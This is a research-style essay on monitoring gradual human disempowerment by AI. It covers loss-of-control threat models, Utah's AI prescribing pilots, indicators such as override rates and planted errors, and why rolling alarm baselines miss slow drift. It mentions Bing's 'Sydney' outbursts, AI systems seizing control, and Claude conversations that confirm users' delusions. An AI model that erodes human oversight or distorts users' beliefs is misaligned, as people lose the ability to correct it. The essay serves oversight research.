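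A reference point for human influence is harder to find. An accident investigator could look up how often Douglas originally wanted the jackscrew greased, but no manual specifies how much influence citizens should have over their economy. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point. The starting point is also less healthy than their argument may suggest. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the argument but objects that present institutions are often terrible at giving people what they want. The drift could therefore have begun long before AI. A baseline set today would include those earlier losses, though it would still make any further loss visible.

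Precursor events are the weakest point. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, news stories followed, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which were easy to prompt into similar behaviour. Sydney shows a cultural pattern spreading partly through machines, but the harm was small and the link to a loss of human influence is weak. A stronger example would be an agency that wanted to take back a task from its software and found that no one on the staff could still do it.

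No one can settle in advance whether the response is insufficient. Competition gives firms and countries a reason to ignore warnings, but they haven't yet had a clear warning of this kind. Designers shouldn't wait for this criterion to be met.

The point beyond which human influence is critically weakened is unknown, and there may be no sharp boundary. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points as an open research question.

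If the loss of human influence happens as described, it would proceed in small steps that succeed locally, towards an unknown boundary, and the reference point for judging it would probably move as well. The case for precursors is thin, and the response is still to come. The similarities are enough reason to design monitoring for a slow hazard, but they don't establish that the drift is under way. Establishing that would take indicators and data, which need separate treatment.

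### No wreck to investigate

Gradual disempowerment is harder to monitor than industrial drift because people may have no chance to learn from a failure. After Flight 261 crashed, the NTSB could recover the jackscrew and work back through decades of paperwork. An economy that slowly stopped responding to people might never have an equivalent moment. On Kasirzadeh's account there would be one, but it would be a collapse that nobody recovers from, so it would come too late for anyone to apply its lessons.

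The other difference is that losing human influence over institutions also weakens people's ability to correct those institutions, because they would use that influence to do it. A worn jackscrew, by contrast, did not make the mechanics worse at measuring wear.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Each part can fail separately. A regulator who reads only AI-written summaries of AI-run markets may no longer be able to tell what is happening in them. A minister who can't evaluate an AI system's advice has lost much of the ability to decide, and an agency that has let its trained staff go may be unable to intervene even when everybody agrees that it should.

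The monitoring therefore needs to depend as little as possible on the systems it monitors. A late warning is also less useful than it would be in a factory, because people's ability to act on it may have shrunk in the meantime.

### Fast, visible and voluntary?

Humans could lose their influence over AI-run systems within a few years, so "gradual" may be a misleading word. thezvi reports an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. A change that fast would presumably be obvious in employment, company ownership and public spending, so it may seem wrong to compare it with a jackscrew that wore down out of sight.

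Whether a change counts as slow depends on how often people check and how much the measurement normally varies. Suppose the share of an organisation's decisions that people make falls from 90 to 10 percent in five years. An alarm for sudden jumps would miss the monthly fall of 1.3 percentage points, but an annual comparison would easily detect the yearly fall of 16 points. The main difficulty with a fast drift is that it leaves time for very few reviews. A parliament that reviewed the matter every two years would do so only twice in those five years.

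Creeping crises show that visible markers don't guarantee a response. The worst harm may also come well after the chance to prevent it. The AI researcher known as davidad, quoted by thezvi, put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away. These were one person's guesses, but the order of events is plausible, and it would mean that life looked normal for years after the outcome was fixed.

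A deeper objection is that delegation is not a loss of influence. People who hire an accountant or a manager usually get more of what they want, and they can end the arrangement. According to thezvi, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed that humans would own the AI systems and so control them. Chin and colleagues' definition gives the objection some support because it includes different levels of control. A person can give up control over a minor matter, such as a car's route, and still control the destination.

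Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself show that people have been disempowered. People may keep real decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define the loss of influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it, and they require separate evidence for each stage leading to that point.

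In reply, thezvi argues that ownership and oversight may survive in name only. Owners who let their AI act alone would outcompete owners who insisted on checking it. A supervisor who doesn't understand the decisions, and who expects to be fired for slowing things down, will probably approve whatever the system proposes. Everyone might prefer more human control, but a firm that introduced it alone would lose ground to its competitors.

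This reply depends on how strong the competition is, which will vary. A tax office, for example, has no rival that can take its taxpayers. The objection therefore refutes any claim that handing a task to AI is harmful in itself. It also gives a monitor specific questions to check: whether the organisation could take the task back, how long that would take, and who still knows how to do it. If nobody can answer them, the claim that the handover is reversible is unsupported.

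### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both scenarios for treating society as passive. In Jedlička's reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. extend present trends into the future and consider only feedback that makes matters worse. But people interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers won rules on AI in 2023 after a strike. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were.

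Countries also differ: the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects backlash in some places and deeper dependence in others, rather than the same gradual decline everywhere. People might even prevent disempowerment because predictions of it frightened them.

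This is a strong criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but it exaggerates a little in describing them as all reinforcement and no resistance. Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries, and she describes a society whose capacity to correct itself diminishes, which implies that it had some to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and argue that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could stop it early.

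Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Another concession is that societies' past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee that they will escape this one, since only the survivors are around to draw the lesson.

The dispute matters less for monitoring than it might seem. Resistance of the kind Jedlička describes begins when people notice what is happening to them, and a good record of the trend would help them notice. The branching does affect monitoring, because observers who expect a smooth trend could mistake a temporary reversal, such as a strike that wins a year's delay, for the end of the trend.

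Finally, some people who accept the whole argument would still work on other risks, because a twenty-year record of human influence would be of no use if a powerful AI system seized control next year. thezvi divides the dangers into two phases. In Phase 1, humanity has to survive misaligned AI and catastrophic misuse. Gradual disempowerment belongs to Phase 2, and is a threat only if humanity survives Phase 1.

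This may well be right as a rule for dividing scarce research money. It is a less convincing reason to put off monitoring, because firms and governments are already handing over tasks to AI, and nobody can measure the starting point later. The problems also overlap, since a government that had lost its technical staff through years of delegation would be poorly placed to handle a sudden emergency. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, with many separate bodies monitoring particular sectors and sharing their findings. That seems a sensible division of labour, though she doesn't say who would combine the findings.

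### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that adults submit facial images and clinical information through an app from the company Nolla Health, and the system chooses among treatments approved in advance. It can prescribe only products applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that subscriptions start at $4.99 a month.

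Physician review loosens in stages. Utah used a similar plan for an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions (described in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a bulletin from the law firm Dinsmore).

| | Renewals (January 2026) | Acne (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may issue | Renewals of existing prescriptions | First prescriptions and refills |
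| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 renewals in each drug class | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards, daily | No such stage | Second stage, covering 500 patients |
| Lasting check | About 10 percent, chosen at random | A sample, reviewed weekly |

The acne pilot has much in its favor. It starts with a low-risk condition and full review, and the system can't improvise a treatment. It ends on 5 October 2027, so continuing it will require a new decision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't grant an exemption without the agency that regulates the industry. The pilot could also bring a real benefit, since Nolla says that about one in three Americans live in areas short of health care. Alaska Airlines would have been much safer if it had lengthened its maintenance intervals with this much checking.

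The pilot is a small step that earlier results made easier. Nolla itself reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that reported incidents in the renewal pilot ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk" for patients. Results like these are a fair reason to continue, but each step in a slow hazard can also look successful on its own.

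Rare errors are harder to rule out. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients, the chance of at least one among the first 100 is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. Among the first 500 it is about 39 percent. Even if doctors reviewed every case in both stages and missed nothing, they would probably not see the mistake. Detection gets slower once they review only a sample. If they review 10 percent of cases, they would find an average of one such error in every 10,000 patients.

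The published stages also depend on patient numbers. In another of its pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relaxes review only if doctors agree with more than 98 percent of the system's decisions, and later more than 99 percent. That rule is better because it depends on performance. But agreement can rise either because the system has improved or because the doctors have got used to its choices, which may happen if they see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion.

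The state has already been warned about the earlier of its pilots. In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the renewal agreement only afterwards. The state acknowledged the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

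The state has since added three pilots: Nolla's, another for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. But Nolla worked with the medical board before its launch, and outside doctors reviewed the design. This looks like the kind of pushback Jedlička expects, and it may have improved the procedure without changing the direction. Separately, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that federal law may require approval of the system as a medical device.

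None of this makes the pilot a case of disempowerment. Patients can still see a doctor, doctors still know how to treat acne, and the state can let the agreement lapse. But the terms of a single pilot can't limit the total authority that AI systems gain across all pilots. In January, Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, another law firm's newsletter, described the AI's authority as covering "only … prescription renewals, not initial prescribing". Nine months later the state allowed initial prescribing for one mild condition. This is a modest extension of the renewal pilot, but it is the second step since 2025, when no state had yet let an AI system renew a prescription on its own.

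## Choosing what to measure

A high agreement rate like Nolla's doesn't show whether doctors still influence the prescriptions. Many of the figures an organisation already keeps about its AI systems have this problem, because people chose them to show whether the service works. The organisation needs separate indicators to show whether people still influence the service.

### What makes an indicator usable

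A usable indicator tracks human influence, not just the amount of AI in use. Its meaning stays the same over the years, people can collect it often enough to act on it, and it doesn't depend on the people or systems it is used to assess.

Many of the easiest numbers to find are measures of AI use. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) brings together corporate investment in AI ($252.3 billion in 2024), adoption by firms, robot installations and the electricity demand of data centres, and argues that no single one of them captures the change under way. These figures suit that purpose, but they are poor measures of human influence. A hospital that doubled its use of AI to type up doctors' notes would raise them without any doctor losing a say in treatment. If another hospital let software it already owned decide which patients to see first, the figures would hardly change. Anyone considering an indicator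 can test it against both cases. It should move when people lose influence while AI use stays the same, but not when AI use doubles while people's influence stays the same.

Keeping a measure's meaning constant is hard. "Decisions made by staff" is a clear enough category until an agency starts counting clicks on an "approve" button as decisions. The count can then hold steady even as staff stop making the decisions themselves.

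How often to measure depends on how fast the change happens. A yearly survey would not be frequent enough for a decline that could be complete in five years.

NASA's anomaly reports were not independent, because they depended on what its own staff still considered abnormal. Supervisors would have the same problem if they judged an AI system by summaries it wrote itself. Arms control has a better model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical but permitted SS-25, without having to rely on the owner's word. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI systems lack comparable methods of verification. The nearest equivalent for measuring human influence is probably a test that an outsider sets and marks.

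### Formal authority and effective influence

A person has formal authority over a decision if the rules require their approval. They have effective influence if a different judgement from them would have changed the outcome. The two usually go together, so a signature has long been an acceptable record of both.

AI could separate formal authority from effective influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the first could persist after the second had disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass the laws but rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. An oversight board might review the results, but only with the help of more AI.

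Effective influence can be written as a difference between two probabilities. If a decision has two possible outcomes, A and B, then

influence = P(A happens when the person favours A) − P(A happens when the person favours B)

The result is 1 if the person's recommendation is always followed and 0 if it makes no difference. Suppose a bank grants 95 percent of the loans that its loan officer recommends and 90 percent of those the officer advises against. The officer signs every file, but the difference between the two rates is only 0.05. Even that may overstate the officer's influence, because the officer and the software read the same application and will often agree for the same reasons. The officer's influence is easier to judge from the cases where the two disagree.

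Sienicki and Sienicki also use a scale from 0 to 1 as a conceptual shorthand for effective human agency. They warn that someone has to decide which forms of influence matter, and that a single score doesn't show how influence is distributed. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone has some influence, or that half the people have all of it.

When people lack time to review what they sign, their approval can become a formality without anyone intending it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports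 that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a human.

None of this shows that Anthropic's staff have lost influence. They may read the parts that matter, and Wilmers and colleagues found that employees were building tools to monitor the agents' work. But the easiest way for a firm to remove those delays would be to ask people less often or have them answer faster, so it is worth recording how much human attention each decision gets. This record can't prove that a review was careful, but it can reveal reviews that were too quick to be careful, such as when an official approves 400 cases in an hour, an average of nine seconds each.

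### Overrides and planted errors

The most direct evidence of effective influence is how often reviewers change what the AI system proposed. This override rate is cheap to collect, since most case-handling software already stores both the proposal and the final decision. Unfortunately it is ambiguous in the same way as Nolla's agreement figure. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they change by mistake. Then

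override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The same override rate can conceal very different numbers of uncaught errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors and never override a correct decision. The override rate is then 8 percent. If it has fallen to 2 percent some years later, the system may have improved and now be wrong only 2.5 percent of the time, which leaves uncaught errors in 0.5 percent of all decisions. Or the system may still be wrong 10 percent of the time while the reviewers catch only 20 percent of its errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 8 percent of all decisions, 16 times as many.

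The organisation can find out which it is by planting cases with a known mistake in the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The share they catch is a direct estimate of *c*, and dividing the override rate by it gives a rough estimate of *e*. With 2 percent overrides and a 20 percent catch rate, the system is still wrong about 10 percent of the time.

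When planted errors are used to test reviewers, the reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, and someone has to withdraw any they miss before a real person is harmed. The team that plants the errors should not report to the manager whose department is being tested. Planting an error in one case in ten will make reviewers more alert than usual, but planting errors very rarely will make the results too noisy to use. Even with 100 planted errors, a result of 80 catches is consistent with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent, so a decline of two percentage points a year could go unnoticed for a long time.

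Keeping the test the same also conflicts with keeping it relevant. A new AI model makes new kinds of mistakes, and reviewers may do very well on its predecessor's errors. An organisation could keep a core set of comparable cases, add fresh ones each year and report the two results separately.

A high catch rate doesn't show that people have much influence. Reviewers may be excellent at spotting a wrong date of birth but never question the policy the system applies. Their corrections may also be reversed later, so the record should include each case's final outcome. Neither the catch rate nor the override rate covers decisions that nobody reviews. If an agency stopped human review of routine cases and left people only the difficult ones, its override rate would probably rise, because difficult cases contain more errors. Both rates should therefore be reported with the share of all decisions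 that receive any human review.

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Override rates and planted errors work inside an organisation with a queue of cases, but an economy or a culture has no such queue. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a list of indicators for these larger systems. The table compares their main proposals with the data that exist.

| Proposed indicator | Existing data | Main gap |
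|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | | |
| Labour's share of GDP | Official statistics, every quarter | Shows who gets paid, not who decides |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official series | No agreed way to attribute income to AI |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No regular series | Firms don't have to report it |
| Scale of unsupervised AI spending | No regular series | Payment records exist, but inside firms |
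| **Culture** | | |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Scattered estimates | No reliable way to tell who made what |
| Prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI | Surveys and studies of conversations | Few repeated, comparable measurements |
| **Politics** | | |
| Complexity of legislation | The texts of laws, which are public in most countries | Complexity has many causes besides AI |
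| Role of AI in law, policy and security | Scattered disclosures | The most important uses may be secret |
| Whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Expert ratings and election records | Experts and records can disagree |

Data are most plentiful where somebody already collected them for another reason, while the proposals that come closest to measuring effective influence, those on corporate decisions and unsupervised spending, have the least. Spending looks easier to start with, because a payment leaves a record, a company can log whether a person approved it, and an auditor can check the log. But the log would record only formal approval, so someone would also have to find out whether anyone ever refuses a payment.

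The complexity of legislation is a weaker measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose it as a proxy for how well people can understand the law, but legislatures were passing thousand-page bills long before AI could draft them, and AI might make complicated laws easier for ordinary people to follow. Testing how well people understand laws would take longer, but the results would be much easier to interpret.

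Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how power moves between societal systems, for instance through AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation. Lobbying registers name clients and sums of money, but they generally don't record whether a person or a machine wrote the argument. All of these proposals need a way to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to do this. The same problem arises with each of the existing data series.

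### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of US income has the longest record of any indicator on the list. It is the compensation of employees (wages, salaries and benefits) divided by gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing goods and services in the country. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles the national accounts, publishes both figures every quarter, with annual data back to 1929. Employees now receive roughly half of gross domestic income.

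In 1970 the share was about 58 percent. It has since fallen by an average of less than 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to notice from one year to the next. The decline is a good example of drift, but most of it came before 2022, when ChatGPT introduced the general public to language models. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the market power of large firms and earlier kinds of automation. We can't use the series to separate these causes from one another or from AI, and a boom in AI companies' profits could lower the share even if AI had replaced no workers.

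The 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour's share differs from the official figures because they used the Penn World Table, an international dataset that also counts part of what self-employed people earn as labour income. Both measures are reasonable, but taking the earlier figure from one and the latest from the other would exaggerate the decline.

The labour share does well on three of the four conditions. It is published every quarter, its definition is fairly stable (though the agency revises recent figures), and the statisticians who compile it have no stake in the result. It is weak on the remaining condition because income and influence can diverge. A pensioner earns no wages but still has influence through voting and spending. Conversely, a firm could pay thousands of people good salaries to approve decisions that they never change, and the labour share would stay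 high. The series does measure roughly how much the economy still needs people's work, which is central to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

### How people delegate to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index measures more closely how people hand over tasks. Since the first report, Anthropic has sorted conversations with Claude into five types. In the two that count as automation, the user either gives an instruction and takes the result ("translate this document") or returns only to pass on feedback. In the three that count as augmentation, or collaboration, the user develops the work together with Claude, asks it to check something, or tries to learn.

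In the September 2025 report, Anthropic classified about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai, its consumer website, as automation. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the figure was 77 percent. By November 2025, 45 percent of use on Claude.ai was automated and 52 percent was collaborative, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. PPC Land reported that collaboration reached 53 percent in February 2026. If anything, consumers were delegating slightly less.

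This result is neither reassuring nor alarming, because another measure of delegation, taken from the same conversations, moved in the opposite direction. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) also rated how much autonomy users gave Claude, and that rose between November and February. The mix of conversations changed too. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the week of the sample, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent as more casual users signed up. Coding was moving from the website to other products.

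That last change matters most. Anthropic's June 2026 report compares ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks, with Claude Code, in which Claude works on longer tasks with less direction. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average on a 1-to-5 scale of autonomy. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same work. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

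A simple calculation shows how migration between products can hide a trend. Say that 45 percent of chat use and 77 percent of business use is automated, and neither figure ever changes. If business use grows from 20 to 50 percent of the total, the automated share of all use rises from 51 to 61 percent. Somebody who followed only the chat figures would see a flat line. (The two growth figures are invented, but the direction of travel is not.)

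Anthropic acknowledges in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, and the text of the report gives no overall split between automation and augmentation to compare with earlier ones. An earlier break came in February, when automation in the business data dropped sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. These are sensible responses to a changing product, but they leave a series that is only about a year and a half old without a stable meaning. The series is also updated infrequently. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still gave 26 June as its last update.

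Even a perfect measure of delegation would not measure human influence. Having a letter translated counts as automation, for example, but the person who asks for it has lost nothing. In the June report's survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security and reported learning as much as anyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and that users' skills could be eroding anyway. The Index also covers only the customers of one company, which both sells the product and classifies the conversations. To check the trend, outside researchers would need access to at least a sample of the underlying data.

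### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) try to measure loss of influence more directly in *Who's in Charge*. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver is no less empowered on this definition.

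A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to rate this potential in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, on a four-step scale from none to severe. The potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot, was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential for users to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those about software development.

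The researchers also looked for signs of resulting harm, such as users who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. They found distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to measure a trend the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It rose partly because people talked more about sensitive subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

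Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. New Claude models came out at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase took several months, which doesn't look like the effect of a release alone. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the people giving ratings may have changed. The data also can't rule out that the worrying share rose because other kinds of rated conversations became less common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and many of the others are complaints about simple failures. If the model improves and the other 950 fall to 475, the worrying share climbs from 5 to 9.5 percent with no additional worrying conversations.

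The ratings are also fairly coarse. In the validation test, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale the model could still confuse mild with moderate, and the trend depends on that distinction. A constant bias would do little harm to the trend, but a bias that changed with the style of newer models could create a false trend.

Customer satisfaction may be a misleading measure of human influence. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, but users who had taken on false beliefs were still pleased. A satisfaction score would therefore tend to improve as this kind of problem grew, at least until people noticed it.

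The study covers individuals in single conversations with one company's product, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that effects on individuals could be linked to that loss, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output no longer reflects what their human members value. Testing this hypothesis would mean following the same people and their work over time.

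### Lessons from democratic backsliding

Political scientists have been measuring a gradual loss of human influence for much longer. They study democratic backsliding, the slow weakening of democratic institutions, usually by an elected government. Such a government might create a new media regulator, redraw the electoral districts and lower the retirement age for judges. Each step can be legal, and supporters can often point to another democracy with a similar rule. Elections continue, so citizens keep their formal authority, but their votes count for less.

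The best-known data come from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its Electoral Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on matters such as election fairness and press freedom. Much of the index relies on the judgement of country experts. Several experts usually answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for how strict each one is.

Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2024) used this index to build the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, which defines a decline by its accumulated size. An episode of autocratisation, or movement away from democracy, can begin in a year when the score falls by at least 0.01, but it enters the dataset only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends when the score recovers by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over several, or when five years pass without a further fall of at least 0.01.

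Suppose a country starts at 0.80 and loses 0.02 every year. No single year looks like a crisis, and the uncertainty around a score is usually wider than 0.02. After five years the country has lost 0.10 and the whole period counts as one episode, though nobody can confirm the episode before the fifth year. An alarm that required a drop of 0.05 in a year would never have gone off. However, a country that lost 0.009 a year would fall by 0.18 in 20 years without starting an episode, because no year reaches the minimum drop of 0.01. The rule needs some minimum, or random fluctuations would start episodes everywhere. This means that even a method designed for slow change misses declines below a certain speed.

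The larger dispute is about the scores themselves. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) notes that most evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy rests on expert judgement. The paper collects indicators that require less judgement, including whether ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders get around term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. These indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

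Little and Meng considered two explanations for the mismatch. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read so much about backsliding, and may now mark down conduct they would once have let pass. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't affect the countable facts. Little and Meng thought the evidence did not justify the claim of a major global decline, but they could not rule one out. Their argument was about the world average, so it is compatible with severe backsliding in particular countries.

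Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that countable indicators leave out much of what democracy means and also require judgement. They doubted that growing pessimism among experts explains the decline. The first point is strong, because a ruling party's election results alone don't show how free the contest was. But several of the researchers work on V-Dem and were defending their own instrument, and a shift in experts' standards is difficult to disprove with ratings from the same experts.

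Anyone measuring human influence over AI-run systems should expect the same argument. The number of decisions people sign could stay level for years while their signatures lost their effect, just as elections can continue after they have lost theirs. Expert ratings of human control could fall because news about AI had become more alarming, or rise because the experts had got used to it. Having raters score a few undated old cases each year, mixed in with the new ones, would help show whether their standards had changed. V-Dem uses a related method to see how strict each of its experts is, asking them to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries.

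An organisation can also test its safeguards by slipping a bad decision into its own queue and seeing whether anyone stops it. Political scientists can't run the equivalent test on a country, because they can't rig a national election to find out whether the courts would object.

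## Fixing the reference so that drift stays visible

An organisation that has chosen its indicators still needs something to compare them with. If reviewers catch 74 percent of planted errors, that could be an improvement or a decline, depending on what share they caught before. Most monitoring software compares each reading with an adaptive baseline, an estimate of "normal" that it recalculates from recent data. The alternative is a fixed reference, a past state recorded once and left unchanged.

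### Why software recalculates "normal"

Suppose a website's traffic grows by 1 percent a week and also varies randomly, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation, written σ) of about 5 percent. If an alarm is set 3σ, or 15 percent, above the first week's traffic, growth alone will reach that level in about 14 weeks. From then on the alarm will sound most of the time although nothing is wrong. Seasonal patterns, such as a tax office's yearly rush before the filing deadline, also cause false alarms, and after enough of them people switch the alarm off.

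An adaptive baseline adjusts for growth because it rises with the data. A short one also adjusts for seasonal change, which is small within a week or two. *FluBreaks*, which compared ways of detecting epidemics from Google Flu Trends, mentions this protection against seasonal change as a known benefit of a short baseline.

Adaptive thresholds also save work. Few organisations have the staff to choose hundreds of thresholds by hand and keep them up to date. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*, a guide for users of its Azure cloud service, points out that one adaptive rule can cover hundreds of metrics, and that users don't have to know the right threshold for any of them.

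### How far the baseline lags

Suppose a metric rises by *c* every day, and the baseline is the mean of the previous *w* days. Those days are between 1 and *w* days old, so their average age is (*w* + 1)/2 days. Today's reading therefore exceeds the baseline by

gap = *c*(*w* + 1)/2

Once the trend has lasted *w* days, the gap stops growing, however long the trend goes on.

Exponential smoothing, another common method, moves the baseline a fraction λ of the way toward each new reading. The trend adds *c* to the gap every day and the smoothing removes a fraction λ of it. The two balance when λ × gap = *c*, so

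gap = *c*/λ

Take a ten-day baseline, an alarm at 3σ above it, and a drift of 0.02σ a day. The gap is 0.02σ × 11/2, or 0.11σ. Without drift, and if the random variation follows a bell curve, one reading a day would exceed the upper line about 0.5 times a year. With drift, a reading needs to be only 2.89σ above its own average to set off the alarm, which happens about 0.7 times a year. That is one extra alarm every five years or so, while the metric moves 7.3σ in a single year. (These figures treat the ten-day mean as exact. Its own random error would raise them to about 0.8 and 1.1.)

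The same drift, measured from a fixed reference, reaches the 3σ line after 150 days. The first alarm would probably come sooner, within about 60 days, because random variation pushes some readings over the line early.

A longer baseline helps less than it seems. At this rate of drift, the baseline would have to cover 299 days to open a gap of 3σ. But many systems also recalculate the standard deviation from the same window, and a trend spreads out the readings in it. Over 299 days the drift would double the estimated standard deviation, so the gap would be only 1.5 times the new estimate.

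The gap between a metric and any moving reference depends on how fast the metric is changing. A fixed reference shows how far the metric has moved in total, which usually matters more for a slow hazard.

### Rolling references in use

Microsoft's software calculates the upper and lower bounds from the last 10 days of data, and Microsoft acknowledges in the guide that "Slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert." The software does recognise long outages and leave them out of its calculations so that, as Microsoft explains in a newer version of the guide, an outage doesn't become the new normal. This works because an outage looks different from the days around it, but it doesn't help with a slow drift, which contains no unusual days to leave out.

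Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar tool, which trains on up to two weeks of data and retrains as the values change, according to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*. If a metric drifted by 0.02σ a day, a plain 14-day mean would trail it by 0.15σ. Amazon's model also accounts for trends, so it might build the drift into its predictions and trail by even less. According to AWS's support pages, a sudden surge in the previous 14 days can also show up in the model's expected range.

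AWS also publishes a sample rule for people who want to build their own alarm. Its upper limit is the median of the last 60 minutes of readings plus three standard deviations of those readings. Suppose a metric climbs in a straight line, with one reading a minute and no random variation. Once the climb has filled the hour, each new reading is only about 1.8 standard deviations above the median, so the alarm doesn't go off. This holds however steep the climb is, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the slope.

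These tools are sensible for their usual job of detecting a server that has suddenly started to fail. But an agency might feed its override rate or its share of human-reviewed cases into the same software and mistake the absence of alarms for evidence that nothing has changed.

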